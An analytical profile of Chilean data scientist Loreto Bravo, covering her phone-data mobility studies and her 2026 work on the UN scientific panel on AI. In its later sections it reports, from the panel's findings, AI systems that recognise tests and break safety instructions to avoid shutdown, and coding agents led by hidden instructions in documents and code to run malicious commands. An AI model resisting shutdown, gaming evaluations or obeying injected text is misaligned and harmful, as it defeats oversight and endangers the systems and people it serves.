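Chile imposed its COVID-19 quarantines by comuna, so one comuna could be in lockdown while its neighbour had no travel restrictions. No official mobility figures existed at that level. *A dataset to assess mobility changes in Chile following local quarantines* (Pappalardo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2023) provides them, based on 31 billion data-use records of 5.4 million users from 26 February to 20 September 2020. Bravo and Ferres again co-authored the paper.

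The team counted a movement whenever a device switched from one antenna to another, then divided each comuna's daily total by the number of users living there. They located users' homes by night-time activity, using a method similar to the rule that performed best in the earlier test. Separate indices cover movements within a comuna and between comunas.

The average index fell 27.6%, from 7.13 in the week of 9 March to 5.16 in the week of 22 June. Comunas outside quarantine showed no significant reduction. The effect also weakened over time, even as more people came under quarantine. This fits the authors' suggestion that restrictions become less effective, but the comparison is not an experiment, because the government chose where and when to impose them.

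A switch between antennas is not necessarily a trip, and some antennas serve two comunas. The team had no local figures to check their index against, but at the regional level it had a correlation of 0.7 with Google's mobility reports. The Ministry of Science published the data, and Pappalardo and colleagues report that all levels of the Chilean government used them.

*The social stratification of internal migration and daily mobility during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Elejalde, Ferres and colleagues, 2024) used this index to compare rich and poor comunas in Santiago. In 2017 the change in daily movement over the year had almost no relation to income. In 2020 the correlation was −0.69, with richer comunas cutting their movement more. *The Social Divide of Social Distancing* (2021) had also found that socioeconomic status was the main factor behind differences in mobility between the city's comunas.

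The newer part of the study is about moving away. Elejalde and colleagues followed about a million Santiago devices in each of three years and counted a person as a migrant if their home antenna in November was in a different region from the one in March. They used a separate set of devices for arrivals. The estimates for the city are:

| Year | Arrivals | Departures | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
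| 2017 | 130,000 | 95,000 | +35,000 |
| 2020 | 125,000 | 160,000 | −35,000 |
| 2022 | 150,000 | 130,000 | +20,000 |

The losses in 2020 came mainly from richer comunas. A comuna's average income explained 57% of the variation in its departure rate that year, but very little in 2017. People who left showed no clear preference for rural destinations, despite talk of a flight to the countryside.

For 2017, the method's estimates of movement between Santiago and other regions closely match the census, with correlations of 0.93 for arrivals and 0.96 for departures. For flows between individual comunas, the correlations fall to 0.64 and 0.51, so those estimates are less certain. Under the study's definition, a family that spent the pandemic in its beach house also counts the same as one that left for good. And because the study uses the average income of each comuna, it cannot show that a comuna's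 richer residents were the ones who left.

### Domestic violence and women's trips

*Linking physical violence to women's mobility in Chile* (Contreras, Candia and colleagues, 2023) compared 34 comunas in Santiago. Hugo Contreras led the project, Ferres handled the mobility data, and Bravo contributed to the interpretation and writing. The study used 20,750 police records of domestic violence against women, all from 2017, but its call records, from 418,624 users (51% women), cover May to July 2016.

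Women made fewer trips in comunas with more reported physical violence, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation for psychological violence was only −0.38. In the regressions, an extra 100 reported cases of physical violence per 100,000 women was associated with roughly one fewer trip, compared with an average of 29. This estimate changed little when the team controlled for women's education and employment and for the segregation of men and women into different occupations.

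Contreras and colleagues argue that the results point to a potential causal effect of violence on mobility, but the study's design can't establish one. It compares places rather than women, so it doesn't show that the women who suffered violence were the ones who travelled less. The trips also predate the police reports, but the team notes that the pattern of violence barely changed between 2016 and 2017 (a correlation of 0.953).

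Poverty is an obvious alternative explanation. Physical violence was almost as closely related to women's education (−0.86) as to their trips, and such factors are hard to separate with 34 comunas. The models have no term for public transport or distance from the city centre. The paper acknowledges that unmeasured factors may be at work and that many cases never reach the police. The data do support a strong association between more reported physical violence in a comuna and less travel by women there.

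Most of the team continued without Bravo in Contreras, Candia and colleagues (2025), in *Feelings of insecurity as a gender-specific constraint on urban mobility*.

### One operator's customers

All these studies rely on data from Telefónica's customers, but they report different figures for its market share. For 2016, Graells-Garrido and colleagues put it at 33% and Contreras and colleagues at about 40%. The quarantine paper gives 29–32%, and the migration paper gives 21–25%, depending on the year.

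The number of Telefónica customers living in each comuna closely follows the census. This is the usual defence of the data, but it does not show that customers resemble their neighbours. Beiró and colleagues point out that the company had invested heavily in 4G, which tilted its customer base towards richer people.

The mall researchers worked with scrambled phone numbers, and Telefónica kept ownership of the data and controlled access to them. The quarantine team released only totals for each comuna. Customers could opt out of the use of their personal data but not of the billing records. Elejalde and colleagues had no access to users' age or gender, while the call records in the violence study included gender, nationality and socioeconomic status. Only the 65 employees gave individual consent.

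Bravo's affiliations reflect the partnership. The mall paper lists her at both UDD and Telefónica R&D, as does *An individual-level ground truth dataset for home location detection* (Pappalardo, Ferres and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the home-detection study. ANID lists no job at Telefónica, so the second affiliation may only reflect the institute's agreement with the company. The affiliation is still relevant when reading the mall paper, which suggests that profiling customers from phone data could make malls more competitive.

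None of these papers connects her with IMFD, the publicly funded data research centre that *Chile's New Interdisciplinary Institute for Foundational Research on Data* dates to June 2018. Neither ANID nor her faculty page at Universidad del Desarrollo lists a post there. Her documented connection to IMFD is through several earlier co-authors who belong to it. Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile's *Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data* names Marcelo Arenas as director and Juan Reutter as deputy director, and Universidad de Chile's *Instituto Milenio Fundamentos de los Datos* includes Bertossi among the senior researchers.

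### Talks, directorships and girls in engineering

As her research changed, Bravo began speaking to wider audiences. ANID's list for 2016 includes a keynote on the power of data at an event about football and a seminar on health at UDD's medical faculty. That August, she and Pablo García of Telefónica I+D presented their institutions' partnership as an example of collaboration between universities and companies. She gave a TEDx talk in October 2017, and in December she spoke about the professional and ethical challenges of AI in business at a summit held by the retail group Falabella. She spoke about mobility at Maastricht University in 2018 and at the NetSciX conference in Santiago in 2019.

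ANID also lists her as *directora* of Fundación Ingeniosas and Redd, both from 2022. The Spanish title can mean the head of an organisation or a member of its board. Neither entry is marked as full-time, unlike her post at UDD.

In March 2017, Bravo took part in a Women in Data Science event organised in alliance with Stanford University. In an interview with the Chilean newspaper La Tercera, she argued that engineering offers freedom and flexibility, which she considers attractive to women. She said it is vital for girls to have support from their families and those close to them, and that schools should organise activities that show girls they have the potential to work in science.

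## The United Nations scientific panel on AI and her posts in 2026

Bravo still directs UDD's data science institute in 2026, but official sources give different academic ranks for her. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page calls her a full professor at UDD, while ANID lists her as an associate professor there from 2015 to the present. The UN page is undated, but it names the panel's two co-chairs, so it must be from March 2026, when the panel first met, or later. The latest date on the ANID page is 2022, so the UN page is newer, and UDD has probably promoted her since her ANID profile was last updated.

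### How the Assembly chose the panel

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a group of technologists and academics, who proposed an independent scientific panel on AI. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, member states committed to creating one. The General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 with resolution A/RES/79/325, according to the United Nations. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments where the panel presents its annual report.

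More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres put forward his list on 4 February 2026. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told journalists that selection was based on globally recognised expertise in AI and that region and gender also counted, according to Lennon's *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*. The list had 19 women and 21 men. Bravo was the only Chilean and one of three Latin Americans, with Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil.

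The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia, China and European countries voted in favour. The United States had asked for the recorded vote. The objection was that the panel oversteps the UN's mandate, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a notice from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). It concerned the panel as a whole rather than Bravo or any other member.

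The members' term ends on 11 February 2029. They serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government, so Bravo does not represent Chile. Independence from the AI industry is harder to guarantee, since the panel includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. When the journalist Maria Ressa, one of the co-chairs, briefed the Assembly on 19 June, she acknowledged that the panel had felt the pull of both governments and a field that depends heavily on industry money (in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)).

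### The preliminary report

The panel had about three months to write its first report. Its members chose seven themes and formed a working group on each. Members ranked the groups by how useful they thought their expertise would be to each, and could also read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The members met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April, and held more than 60 meetings online.

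The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* came out on 1 July 2026. Bravo is listed as a member, but the panel signed the report collectively and did not attribute chapters to individuals. Members affirm broad agreement with the contents but need not endorse every point. The findings are therefore not a reliable guide to Bravo's own views.

The seven themes are:

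- the science of AI and where it is heading
- its uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance

The panel reviews existing research and may not prescribe policy. The resolution also bars it from covering military AI.

Much of the report concerns what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but they may get it too late to act. One study the panel cites found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Testing has not kept up. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and there is still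 no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

The panel also reports that few countries and companies build the most advanced AI. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models.

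The panel found conflicting evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel thinks differences between national institutions may explain the contrast. It also warns that most of the research covers rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

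Ressa told the Assembly that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it. A fuller annual report is due in 2027, with shorter briefs on particular subjects before then.

### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations (2026) expected more than 30 of the panel's members to attend. In *Loreto Bravo, la experta en IA que expondrá ante la ONU*, an interview for the Chilean newspaper La Tercera, Corvalán (2026) announced that Bravo would speak at the event. Diario Financiero confirmed afterwards that she had taken part.

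Since the panel could not recommend policies, others made the proposals. On the opening day, Guterres proposed three principles for governing AI and argued that companies should show their systems are safe before marketing them to children, according to Cooperativa's *ONU exige un pacto global para proteger a los niños* (2026). Latin American and Caribbean universities and civil society groups had prepared a joint position for the meeting, *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* ("Fair, sovereign and inclusive AI governance", 2026). Afterwards, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, in *La IA avanza más rápido que sus reglas*, proposed closer links between science and public policy and a common baseline for safety.

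### Regulation and Chile's gaps

Bravo can recommend policies when she speaks for herself, and she did so in interviews in July and October. She told La Tercera on 3 July that regulation moves more slowly than the technology and that Chile has major gaps to close before it can benefit fully from AI. She said that we have yet to learn how to turn this technology into a better quality of life.

Two studies in the United Nations report show why that step is difficult. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme saved people's sight because an existing network of clinics could treat those who needed it.

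The other study was a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice problems than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, however, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, a problem that the tutoring system reduced. A country could therefore give every student access to AI and still get worse results, depending on the tool it chose.

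The panel agrees with Bravo that AI is developing faster than regulation, but regulating faster would not be enough. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument already in use, from laws to voluntary company commitments, and found that few include any measure of whether they work. Some countries have also passed AI laws that contradict each other. A government that moves quickly may add to the confusion, though the evidence dilemma means that waiting also has drawbacks.

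### Models for the global South

After Geneva, Bravo discussed dependence on foreign technology in an interview with Diario Financiero on 14 July (Zecchetto, 2026, *Loreto Bravo, directora del Instituto de Data Science UDD*). She argued that countries of the global South should have their own AI models so that they can carry on if their access changes, and called on the region to develop its own systems and capabilities.

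Her concern is realistic. The panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models, and it warns that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over them. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. In June, it partly lifted the restriction on that class of model by announcing a version with added safeguards for general use. But the company made both decisions, and countries without comparable models had to wait for them.

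The main argument against national models is their cost. The panel writes that developing AI now takes so much money, data, computing power, energy and talent that countries may need to form coalitions to pool them. A small country that tries alone could spend heavily on a model that is soon out of date.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, are another, cheaper way to guard against losing access. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers. As the United Nations report explains, the developer cannot then revoke access, and sensitive data can stay in the country. Users can also adapt the model to local needs, but they still need computers to run it and depend on the developer for future versions. Open weights also let people remove the safeguards against misuse.

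Local development can improve quality as well as continuity. The panel describes a national health application whose AI assistant was right in 93% of first-line patient assessments, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. This supports adapting AI to the place where people will use it, but it does not show that a country needs to train a general-purpose model from scratch.

Some regions already share the work of building language models. Leslie Teo, another member of the panel, leads SEA-LION, an open-source model for Southeast Asia. Latin America has Latam-GPT. *ILIA 2025* (2025), an index of AI in the region from CEPAL, the UN's regional economic commission, presents it as a success story. For Chile, a shared model or an adapted open-weight one would probably meet Bravo's goal of continuity at a much lower cost than a national model built from scratch. Either option is compatible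 with her call for the region to develop its own systems.

### Malicious use and control over releases

According to El Mostrador's *Experta ONU, Loreto Bravo y riesgos de Inteligencia Artificial* (9 October 2026), Bravo said on the programme Al Pan Pan that the main risks of AI come from malicious use, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. She proposed more research on defences, which she described as "defendernos de IA con IA" (defending ourselves from AI with AI), and control over the release of new models.

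The evidence on cyberattacks is strong, and it supports her point about defence too. One model used published flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to write reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws first. The developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

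But AI systems used for defence can be attacked too. The panel cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI programming agents were likely to read. In up to 84% of attempts, widely used agents followed the instructions and ran malicious commands. An organisation that gives such an agent access to its systems to protect them may also give attackers a new way in.

The panel is less certain about biological weapons. It reports that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but says the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

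Not everyone on the panel puts the emphasis on malicious users. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs it with Ressa, warned in the United Nations press release that science cannot rule out a catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether people misuse the systems or the systems cause the harm by themselves. The laboratory cases of systems resisting shutdown support his concern, since those systems disobeyed without anyone misusing them. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have already had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, which is also malicious use, but of a different kind from the attacks Bravo named.

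Her proposal to control releases makes most sense for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw one after publishing it. It is less clear who should exercise that control. Companies currently set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and no outside body verifies them. Governments could take over the decision, but the panel found that even most rich countries lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

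Stricter control could also conflict with what Bravo said in July. If developers or governments stop the publication of powerful open-weight models, countries that cannot train their own will lose the cheapest way to secure their access. They may also get the best defensive tools later, as happened with Mythos in April.
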